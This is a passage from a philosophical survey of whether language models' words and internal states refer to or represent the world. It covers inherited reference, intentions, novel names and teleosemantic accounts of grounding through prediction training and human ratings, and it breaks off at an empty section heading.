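Human thought provides clearer counterexamples to the live claim. Cicero can no longer correct anyone's beliefs about him. A newly found letter might lead people to correct them, so a defender of the claim could count traces of a person as well as the person. But the thought that Cicero ate figs on the morning of his tenth birthday is true or false, although any trace of that breakfast has almost certainly disappeared. If the thought is false, nobody who has it could ever detect the mismatch. The example also counts against the detection claim if that claim applies to each thought separately.

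We have even less contact with the future, because it cannot have affected anyone yet. If someone guesses that the first child born in the year 3000 will be left-handed, the guess is about that child, provided there is one. Somebody may eventually check the guess, but far too late to correct the person who made it.

The natural reply is that only the parts of a thought need feedback. People learned to use "fig", "child" and "left-handed" in dealings with figs, children and left-handed people, and they can combine these concepts to describe things beyond their reach, as Leverrier did with "Neptune". This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that a whole thought needs live feedback. They can claim only that the basic concepts got their content through feedback.

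People who have been blind from birth also give us reason to doubt this claim. A blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange is more like red than like blue. She can also be wrong about the colour of something, and other people can correct her. It is hard to deny that her word "red" refers to red, even though she has never seen a colour. Even if she lacks the concept that sighted people have because she doesn't know what red looks like, two people can think of a thing in different ways and still refer to it, as with the morning star and the evening star. Her case shows that feedback need not come through the sense that normally detects the referent, but it doesn't show that she could refer to red without any feedback, since other people corrected her.

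In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that thought does not require senses. Arithmetic is the strongest example. A being with no senses might add a column of numbers, add it again from the bottom, and find a mistake. If such a being is possible, representation in general does not require feedback from the *environment*, though the being would still detect some of its own errors. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the related point that proofs and formal checks can correct errors without access to the physical world.

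Chalmers's argument is much less persuasive for thoughts about dogs than for thoughts about numbers. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody expects a thought about seven to depend on a signal from seven. But dogs do affect things, and a being that had never had any connection with them, even through other people's words, would be in a worse position than Putnam's brain in a vat. The argument therefore leaves room for the narrower claim that basic thoughts about physical things require some past contact with the world.

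### Having content and correcting errors

People may be drawn to the live claim because they confuse having content with being able to catch and repair a new error, which Reynolds treats as separate. A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument whose logs and later checks would expose a mistake. A language model with access only to text might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but the sample can affect what anyone says about it only in the laboratory case.

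Reynolds calls an output *answerable* to its target if discrepancies between the two can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the output. A language model's answerability may be *derivative*, meaning inherited from the past. People measured things, corrected one another and wrote down the results, and a model trained on their writing may benefit from those corrections. *Live* answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the present output. A model has one if it can run the program it has just written and see that a test fails, but not if it has to answer in one attempt.

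Training on human writing is not enough even for derivative answerability. A model might learn from a large body of propaganda that was revised to persuade readers rather than to fit the facts. Those revisions would shape the model just as thoroughly as factual corrections would. For derivative answerability, the model has to inherit the effect of corrections that people made because a claim didn't match the thing it was about.

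What Reynolds calls *corrective control* requires more than live answerability. Every step from a change in the world to a better answer must work. The relevant change must reach the system and register as a discrepancy, and the check must not repeat the original mistake. The result must be specific enough to act on, and the system must act on it in time. Suppose a thermometer has a separate monitor that correctly reports when its readings drift, but the staff ignore every alert. The readings stay wrong because nobody acts on the alerts, even though every earlier step works.

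Reynolds relies on other philosophers' arguments that language models have content, so his distinction won't persuade Bickhard, who thinks an error that a system cannot detect is not an error for that system. But the thought about Cicero's figs supports the distinction without relying on any claim about machines, because the thought has content even though nobody can correct it.

Corrective control is also limited. It belongs to a model together with the tools, records and people connected to it for a particular task, and it covers only what they can check. A model that learned arithmetic with an automatic checker cannot consult one after training unless someone provides it. If a user points out a mistake to a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, the chatbot may correct its answer, but the correction will not carry over to the next user's conversation.

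## Whether a language model's words inherit their reference from human speakers

A language model's words might refer to things even if the model cannot check what it writes. Suppose a model asked about the history of logic answers, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The answer seems false, because Gödel proved this, but it can be false about Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if the name referred to nobody, we could not call anything in a model's biography of Peano true or false.

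Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- *The output refers.* The word "Peano" in the answer picks out Peano.
- *The model refers.* The model uses the word to pick out Peano, as a speaker would.
- *Readers take the output to refer.* People who read the answer understand it as being about Peano.

If the wind blew sand into the shape of the sentence, only the third claim would be true of the marks in the sand. A photocopier can make the first claim true without making the second true. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), imagine that a page about Shakespeare flies into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier doesn't refer to anybody.

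### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens in on messages between two people on land. It learns to use the word "coconut" just as they do. But it has never left the sea, and Bender and Koller argued that it would still not know what the word means. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), discusses their argument, which goes roughly as follows:

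1. To know what "coconut" means, one must be able to connect uses of the word with the world.
2. The octopus has learned only how words occur with other words, and this does not enable it to make that connection.
3. So the octopus does not know what "coconut" means.
4. A language model trained only on text is in the same position.
5. So the model does not know what its words mean.

Premise 4 covers fewer models than it did in 2020, because developers now train many models on images and the results of tasks as well as text. The argument also doesn't yet support a conclusion about reference. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) notes that Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn from text, and did not directly consider whether it could produce meaningful language. To conclude that the model's words don't refer, we would need to add the premise that a word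 refers only if whoever produces it can connect it with its referent. Putnam's elm example counts against this premise, since he could refer to elms without being able to recognise them.

### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen use the same idea to defend the first claim. They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of Peano from a short article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing else about Peano and could not tell him apart from Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

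Now suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. A sceptic will say that the model has access only to the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the training text using words that already referred. That history could determine what the model's words refer to even if the model has no way of knowing about it, just as Luke doesn't know the history of "Peano".

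One thought experiment compares the model to Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" If he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The case suggests that reference does not require ordinary experience of the world. But it is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy presumably wants to get out and means what he writes, and whether a model has such states is part of the dispute.

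Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends mainly on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers who use a name. On Kripke's account, each new speaker must intend to keep the name's reference. This intention can't be very demanding, since small children use names successfully without being able to think about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

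Koch argues that a language model can inherit a name's reference without intending to use the name as earlier speakers did. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to an aardvark, so something must keep a learner's later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. In people, an intention does this, but Koch thinks they need it only when they first learn the name. Afterwards they mostly use the name automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. He argues that training keeps a model's uses in line with earlier ones, because it makes the model use words as people used them in the training texts.

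Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "tiger", and to social terms, such as "money" and "point guard", since people can pass these on in the same way. He also thinks the argument holds under Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant source of speakers' information. A model may have no beliefs about Peano, but it has statistical data about the words that surround his name. These data come from people's writing, so the model's use of "Peano" can refer to whatever was the dominant source of those people's information.

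In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler objects that Koch misdescribes training. Someone could count how often "and" appears in books of philosophy, and the count would be the same whether or not Kant was expressing thoughts when he wrote his. Training likewise uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which, so Wheeler thinks it cannot connect a model to what those people were referring to. He supports this partly with ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works. Those descriptions are weak evidence, but nobody disputes that the first stage of training teaches a model to predict text.

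Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can preserve reference without making any use of what the words refer to. A photocopier, for example, responds only to patterns of ink, but the words on its copies still refer.

Unlike a photocopier, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these could have inherited meaning too. Suppose a simple program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the name comes from one human text and the structure from another. A program that picks single words at random might produce the sentence about Shakespeare by luck. Each word would refer, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because nothing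 in the program's data connected the words.

They think language models are more like the first program, because models trained on intelligible text write intelligible text and models trained on gibberish would write gibberish. So each word in a model's sentence can inherit its reference, and the sentence as a whole can inherit its meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text was intelligible.

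### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history is not enough to determine its reference, even when a person uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because H₂O is in the history of our word and XYZ is in the history of the Twin Earth word. That may explain why our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but it does not explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Oxygen is also in the word's history because every sample of water contains it, as in Dretske's case of the child learning about water.

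Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists may not be enough to make their word "water" refer only to pure H₂O, because chemists use the word in different ways. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and Ostertag points out that even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could if their beliefs and abilities play no part.

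This is a good objection to the view that history alone determines reference, and it is close to the qua problem about pointing at a tiger. But it seems less damaging to the claim that models inherit reference. People's word "water" already referred to H₂O, for whatever reason, before any model learned from their writing. Like a child learning the word, a model that borrows it doesn't have to fix its reference again.

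The objection therefore matters mainly if borrowing a word requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is true.

### Whether every use needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions matter each time someone uses a word, and not only when they learn it:

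1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main support for premise 1 comes from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to.

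They then argue that the point holds for every word. "Boot" can refer to part of a car in British English but refers to footwear in Canadian English, so a speaker's intention must determine which variety she is speaking. More generally, any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of them leads her to speak.

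Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing like this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector, which the network's layers then change to reflect the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of the model BERT, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model may have something that functions partly as Sita's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model cannot encode the fact that its vectors stand for words, since networks of the same design can process images or proteins. This argument concerns what a model's internal states represent, and it counts against the first claim only if the output's meaning depends on those states.

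Premise 1 also seems too strong. Wheeler imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account. Their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL" about buying a car. The name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the reference comes from what Samuel intended when he filled in a form at the bank. If so, earlier intentions can be enough for reference, and perhaps those of the people who wrote a model's training texts can be too.

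They answer that copies are meaningful only if the copying preserves meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, but they deny that a model preserves meaning in this way. To support this, they imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on English\* would have the same weights as one trained on English and would write the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics, and not to whether the text is intelligible.

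In this example, the texts have a different meaning, but speakers of English* can still understand them. The example also resembles Twin Earth, so someone who thinks that reference depends on history can say that the two models' words refer to different things, as Oscar's and his counterpart's words do.

The ambiguity cases do support the narrower conclusion that a model's word may sometimes have no definite reference. If a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, and nothing in its processing favours one kind of bat, there may be no fact about which kind it refers to. Usually there is some context, such as a question about whether any mammals can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that even then readers only pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. On their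 view, the third claim is true of models' outputs and the first two are false.

### Meaning from the language or from the designers

Baggio and Murphy object to the starting point of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They think that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, a word is more like an instruction to the mind of whoever reads it. Luke's message and the ants' trail give readers the same marks, but readers infer different things about Luke's intentions. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither models nor their words can refer, because models lack the mental systems that connect human language with the world.

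Baggio and Murphy also think the argument covers only a few kinds of words. It is unclear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, and "here" usually refers to wherever the speaker is, which makes little sense for a model. They seem right about these words, but this objection doesn't apply to names. Their more basic objection is as much about human language as models, so a fact about models is unlikely to settle it.

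One of their examples may even support Mandelkern and Linzen's view. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. It might write as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, but they think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree and explain why, since the history of the trails does not lead back to the people whose names the trails spell.

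Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's summary of research on electrons true or false. They suggest that the summary could be *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the subject it would have had if a person had written it. For anyone checking the summary, this differs little from saying that its words refer.

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp thinks that the sceptics have considered only one source of meaning, the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words. Words can also get meaning from the language they belong to, whatever their producer believes or intends. Human language has meaning from both sources, while a model's output has it only from the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) as a defence of the view that models' outputs have derived meaning, much as photocopies do.

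Theories by Evans and Millikan help to explain how a language could supply meaning in this way. Evans held that people who know the bearer of a name sustain the practice of using the name, and that others can join in without knowing the bearer. On Millikan's theory, a word has the function of doing whatever has kept people using it. "Dog" has survived because it often gets hearers to think about dogs, and a new use has the same function if it copies earlier ones. A model writes "dog" where it does because people wrote "dog" in similar places, so its uses seem to be copies that have this function too.

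If this is right, a model's words could refer even if nothing inside the model represents anything. Someone who uses an existing word can rely on the reference other people have already given it, whereas a theory of thought has to explain how a state gets content in the first place.

Wheeler bases reference on the intentions of a model's designers instead. In his example, a thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it shows the correct temperature, because people designed it to do that. Developers likewise designed ChatGPT to give true answers in human language, and they largely succeeded. Wheeler accepts that the training texts matter too. If a duplicate of a model arose by accident, without having learned from human writing, it would not produce truths.

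This makes the output's content derived, like that of Dennett's vending machine, so that content may change with the designers' purposes. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to use as a chatbot and another building the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Peano" referred to Peano in the first model's output and to nobody in the second's. For a familiar name, the chain of use gives a simpler explanation, because both models share the same chain.

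Few people in this debate deny that readers take models' words to refer. They disagree about the other two claims:

| Position | Does "Peano" in the output refer? | Does the model itself refer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Not directly considered | No, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye read them |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Probably, if the model belongs to a community that uses the name | Left open |
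| Koch | Yes, because training preserves the reference | Left open, though he has some sympathy with saying yes |
| Ostertag | Not because of its history alone | Doubtful, since he doubts that models have the right intentions |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No |
| Baggio and Murphy | No, though the output may be about Peano | No |
| Pepp | The output has the meaning it gets from the language | Not through beliefs or intentions of its own |
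| Wheeler | Yes, because of the designers' intentions | Only in the way that a thermostat states the temperature |

### A name with no chain behind it

Koch says that training prevents a model from departing from established usage the way the aardvark's owner did. But a user can ask a model to name an aardvark. Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of case the *novel reference problem*. If a model invents a name, the name has no earlier use from which it could inherit a reference.

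When asked to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before.

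Perhaps the name refers to whoever fits the description, since the model did inherit the words in the description. Leverrier introduced "Neptune" in a similar way, but he intended the name for whatever fitted his description, and it is unclear what plays the role of that intention here. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day.

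Lederman and Mahowald's second example avoids this complication. A model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Suppose it draws two towers, calls the left one "Ada" and the right one "Bo", and writes "Ada is taller than Bo." No earlier text could be about these towers, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Yet the sentence seems true if the left tower is taller and false if it isn't.

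One way out is to find some person whose intentions give "Ada" its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* Coelho Mollo and Millière think this stage of training is important for meaning. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model could probably do the task well enough without it.
- *The developers.* A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended every reading to stand for the temperature. The developers' general intentions might cover "Ada" in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald object that the same model would then refer or not depending on which team had built it.
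- *The user.* Perhaps the user intends each new name to refer to whatever the model's description fits best. But a computer might feed the model random prompts, one of which happened to ask for the picture. Lederman and Mahowald think that "Ada" would still refer.
- *The readers.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four. The difficulty is that people can also read a sentence in wind-blown sand. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever choose the interpretation that gives readers the most knowledge, which presumably excludes the sand. But suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rained. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using the English word.

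The objections to deriving a model's reference from its developers or its user are weaker than the objection to deriving it from its readers. Someone who thinks a model's content is derived can accept that it depends on who built the model, much as what Dennett's machine detects depends on its owners. It is also far from obvious that "Ada" refers to anything if nobody asked for the picture.

Another response is that the model itself intends "Ada" to refer to the left tower. This would support the second claim as well as the first. It is easiest to accept under *interpretationism*, which Dennett and Davidson defended. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The explanation must be accurate, cover many different situations and be easy to use.

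Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, since we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants that. But suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict most of this by supposing that the model believes what we told it, which is far easier than predicting it from the model's weights. Lederman and Mahowald stress that beliefs in this sense do not require consciousness.

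Lederman and Mahowald treat the novel reference problem as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. But the argument relies on the judgment that "Ada" refers, and someone who is confident that models have no intentions can reject that judgment instead. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response, which allows that ordinary names in a model's output refer but denies that invented ones do. Its drawback is that "Ada is taller than Bo" would be neither true nor false, although anyone could seemingly check it by looking at the picture.

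Michaelson's idea of an unintentional baptism suggests a way to avoid this problem without attributing intentions to the model. Suppose the user replies "Make Ada shorter" and the model shortens the left tower. Both are now using the name for that tower, and this later use may make the model's first use of the name count as a baptism. Lederman and Mahowald mention theories of this kind as a possible starting point. These theories don't help if nobody takes up the name, but it is also least clear in that case that the name refers to anything.

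This works less well for "Marion Starlight". Even if historians adopted the name for Robespierre, we would still not know whether the model had selected him before it began to write or had only produced a description that fits him best. To find out, we would have to look at what was happening inside the model when it wrote the name.

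## Whether a language model's internal states are about text, beliefs or the world

The word "Paris" in a language model's answer could refer to the city because of how people have used the word, even if nothing inside the model represents anything. Whether the model's internal states also have content is a separate question. Suppose that one pattern of activation occurs when a model processes text about Paris, France, but not text about Paris, Texas, and makes "Seine" more likely to be the next word. This pattern, which we can call the Paris state, might represent the city itself, how people use the word "Paris", or what they believe about the city.

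Philosophers who start from teleosemantics have defended all three answers. They roughly agree that a state is about whatever it was selected to carry information about, but disagree about what that is when a model has learned only from text and people's reactions to text.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's states are about the world. They posted the first version of their paper in April 2023 and published the final one in 2026. In it they distinguish five things that people mean when they call a word or an internal state "grounded":

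- *Referential grounding* connects a representation with the thing it is about. A map of Paris has it, and so does a thought about Paris.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word with representations that belong to the senses or to movement, as "football" may go with the sound and feel of kicking a ball.
- *Relational grounding* connects a word with other words, as "bachelor" goes with "unmarried".
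- *Communicative grounding* is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking someone to repeat an unclear remark.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects a word with stored information, such as the rules that an early medical program called MYCIN used to suggest diagnoses.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect one representation with another without explaining how either connects with the world. They think Harnad's proposal has the same flaw, since tying the word "horse" to a sensory pattern helps only if the pattern is already about horses. They make an exception for the word "and", which may get its whole meaning from the inferences it permits. A model could learn those inferences from text.

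Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects that this still makes reference look like a hook between one word and one thing. Rhee thinks a word refers through a *referential profile*, which includes descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of correcting mistakes. The profile of "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, includes a city, a certain look and a history. A model has no memories of the bridge, but it can inherit the traces people's profiles have left in language. Inside the network, the profile would be spread over many activations shared with other profiles, and the context would determine which parts became active.

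This view may well describe how a model organises what it has learned. But it doesn't tell us whether the Paris state is about the city, because someone could say that the whole profile describes how people use the word "Paris". Rhee supports the view by noting that we judge whether other people refer to something from what they say and do, not by looking inside their minds for a link to it. That explains how we find out that someone refers, but not what reference is. To connect the model with the world, Rhee relies on a causal chain from things to people's practices, then to their language, and then to the model's weights.

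### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière need such a chain too, but they don't think it is enough. For the Paris state to be about Paris, it must meet two conditions:

1. It carries information about Paris, because of some causal connection between the two.
2. A process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easier to meet. Much of the text about Paris comes from people who have been there, or who have read the work of others who have. Even the order of words often mirrors the world. The verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and in "here and there" the nearer place comes first. The model's connection with Paris is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

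One difficulty, which Williams mentions, is that people often write about things that are absent, long gone or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But if the Paris state makes "Seine" more likely than "Rhône", it may be a fairly good sign of what Paris is like, even if it isn't a sign that Paris is nearby.

A state that meets both conditions has what Coelho Mollo and Millière call intrinsic meaning, because its content doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. That content may still depend on the people whose writing carried the information, so intrinsic meaning in their sense doesn't require complete independence from other minds.

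The second condition requires training to be a kind of selection. After each prediction, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the error, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the Paris state helped, the connections that produce it tend to survive or grow stronger. This resembles a rat learning to press a lever more than natural selection, since no weights reproduce and no rival versions die out. Most teleosemantic theorists count that sort of learning as selection. Even Cojocariu (2026), who attacks the whole argument in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is genuine selection, but asks "selection against what?"

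According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, predicting the next token is only a model's *proximate* function. The model may also have an *ultimate* function, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. Whether the Paris state serves an ultimate function depends on why it persisted through training, and developers use several kinds of training.

### What prediction keeps

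In the first stage of training, the error for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 without the Paris state and 0.8 with it, the state reduces the error from 1.61 to 0.22, and training strengthens it. Suppose instead that the text comes from a novel in which the capital is Lyon. If the Paris state leaves "Lyon" with a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.61, and training weakens the state's influence in that context. The calculation does not depend on whether the novel is right about France.

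Williams separates the two possible standards by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that outputs "Warsaw" then gives the wrong answer to a question about Poland, but it still correctly predicts what people write. Similarly, prediction training would alter the Paris state if the writing about Paris changed, even if the city didn't. A change in the city would alter the state through training only if it affected what people wrote.

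A frog, too, can respond to a fly only by responding to the dark speck on its retina. But its ancestors' success depended on getting food, and a frog that swallows a lead pellet goes unfed even if the pellet looks just like a fly. Success in prediction training depends on the text rather than the city, so the comparison with the frog counts against the view that the Paris state is about Paris.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about simpler systems. He analyses one algorithm for producing *word embeddings*, which are vectors that stand for words. According to Umeå University's abstract for a talk of the same title on the same project, this is Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that learns its vectors by predicting which words occur near each other.

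Mallory argues that these vectors are *pushmi-pullyu* representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe something and direct a response. A bee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to it. On this account, a word's embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears. Changing the embedding systematically changes what it describes, much as turning the bee's waggle run changes the direction it represents.

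Word2Vec gives "Paris" the same vector whether the text is about France or Texas, so this analysis doesn't automatically apply to the Paris state, which occurs only when the text is about France. But a similar account seems possible, since "the 'Paris' that occurs near 'Seine' and 'Louvre'" also describes a pattern in text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives such an account for modern language models and concludes that the activations of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together.

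Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, more tentatively than in the rest of their argument, that the most efficient way to predict text is often to track whatever produced it. There are vastly more ways to describe facts than there are facts, so having one state that helps with every sentence about the capital of France, including those in French, is much more efficient than memorising each sentence. If Paris is the common cause of these sentences, training may have kept the state because it tracks Paris.

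This explains well why something like the Paris state would arise, but less well what the state is about. If every text made the same mistake about Paris, the most efficient state would include that mistake, and training would never penalize it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from records of games, and that seems to keep track of the board. But the rules and the list of moves together determine where every piece is, so the example can't show whether the network is tracking the board or the record. It shows that prediction can produce a state that tracks more than the surface of a text, but not what a state is about when the world can change while the text stays the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to give states content about the world only in limited domains.

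They also suggest that a state could acquire a function while a model is answering a single prompt. For instance, a model given a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes can work out codes for other colours. It may be carrying out a kind of optimisation as it processes the examples, although its weights stay the same. This seems a weaker case for a selected function, since the activations disappear once the model has answered, and so no state survives because of what it did.

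### What human ratings keep

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In their simplest example, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If the Paris state leads the model to put the Louvre in the right city, training preserves that state because it helped to produce a true answer. A state can have the function of tracking Paris and still sometimes fail to do so, which is what misrepresentation requires.

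The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model's states have content, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having states with content is separate from producing impressive output. Simple animals have such states but produce nothing impressive, and a system could produce impressive text without them.

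A more serious objection is that raters reward what they believe. If most raters are wrong about which of two churches in Paris is older, they will choose the false answer, and training will strengthen whatever led the model to give it. Even when the raters are right, the churches' ages affect training only through the raters' beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that this stage of training redirects a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. Cojocariu similarly argues that a rater gives the model only a number reflecting a judgment of a text. The model is therefore connected to the world through the raters, who are in contact with it themselves.

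This reasoning may prove too much, because it could also be applied to people. A student who has learned about uranium only from books is marked according to what her examiner believes, but her thoughts are about uranium, not the examiner's opinions. Cojocariu could reply that the student built her concept of uranium from concepts such as "metal" and "heavy", which she acquired by interacting with things, and that a model trained only on text has no such concepts. If that is right, the comparison between models and people who have never seen uranium gives Coelho Mollo and Millière less support than they need.

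They could defend themselves better by pointing out that animals also learn from signals that can mislead. Saccharin can reward a rat for pressing a lever, although it contains almost no energy. We might still say that the rat's state is about food, because the taste of sweetness evolved as a guide to food. Similarly, a rater's approval might count as a guide to the truth, because developers collect ratings for that purpose. On this defence, the Paris state could be about Paris, but its content would be partly derived, because the ratings get their function from the developers' intentions rather than from natural selection.

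Cojocariu thinks grounding belongs to living things. A cat tracking a mouse is in contact with it without using words, and a child meets cats before she attaches the word "cat" to those encounters. A language model starts with words and, on this view, can never work backwards to the encounters. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who take a language model with them. The settlers soon associate the word "outside" with a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air until developers train it on what the settlers write.

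The example shows that the model lacks live feedback, but not that its states lack content. A frog taken to Mars would also keep snapping at dark specks, and its signal would still mean whatever it meant on Earth. Cojocariu says that a photograph doesn't refer to the cat in it, but this doesn't help the case, because a photograph of Judy represents her even if it doesn't refer to her as a name does. The claim about selection is the stronger part of the case, and it doesn't require that only living things can have grounded states.

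### Text that people would accept

Raters also care about whether an answer is polite, helpful and safe. So perhaps a model represents the kind of text that people would find appropriate, rather than the world or anyone's beliefs. Ruyant reaches this conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, which compares language models with maps and scientific models.

Ruyant concludes that norms about proper use determine what something like a map represents, rather than the user's intentions or resemblance. A map of Lisbon, for example, still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it in Brussels. A language model's makers set many of these norms when they choose the training texts, filter out insults and collect ratings. On this view, the model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers have defined. Someone who chats with it is imagining a conversation, and the model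 helps her work out how it would go. The text can later become real, as when she sends it as an email, much as an engineer's imagined bridge can be built.

Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly:

- *Tokens are often only parts of words.* Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for parts of anything in the world. But the letter "c" doesn't stand for part of a cat either, and "cat" still refers to cats.
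- *The training data are texts.* A network trained on data about molecules represents molecules, so one trained on texts should represent something linguistic. But data about molecules are usually numbers that instruments have recorded, and we don't conclude that the network represents only the instruments.
- *The makers call them language models.* This matters if norms determine what a model represents, but many makers also offer their models as a way to find out about the world, which Ruyant regards as encouraging misuse.

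These reasons are not very strong, and Ruyant is also answering a different question from Coelho Mollo and Millière. A map gets its content from the people who make and use it, so if a language model represents things as a map does, its content is also derived from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what the model's internal states represent, whether or not anyone uses the model as a map. A model could be a tool for imagining appropriate text and still contain a state that is about Paris.

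### What success keeps

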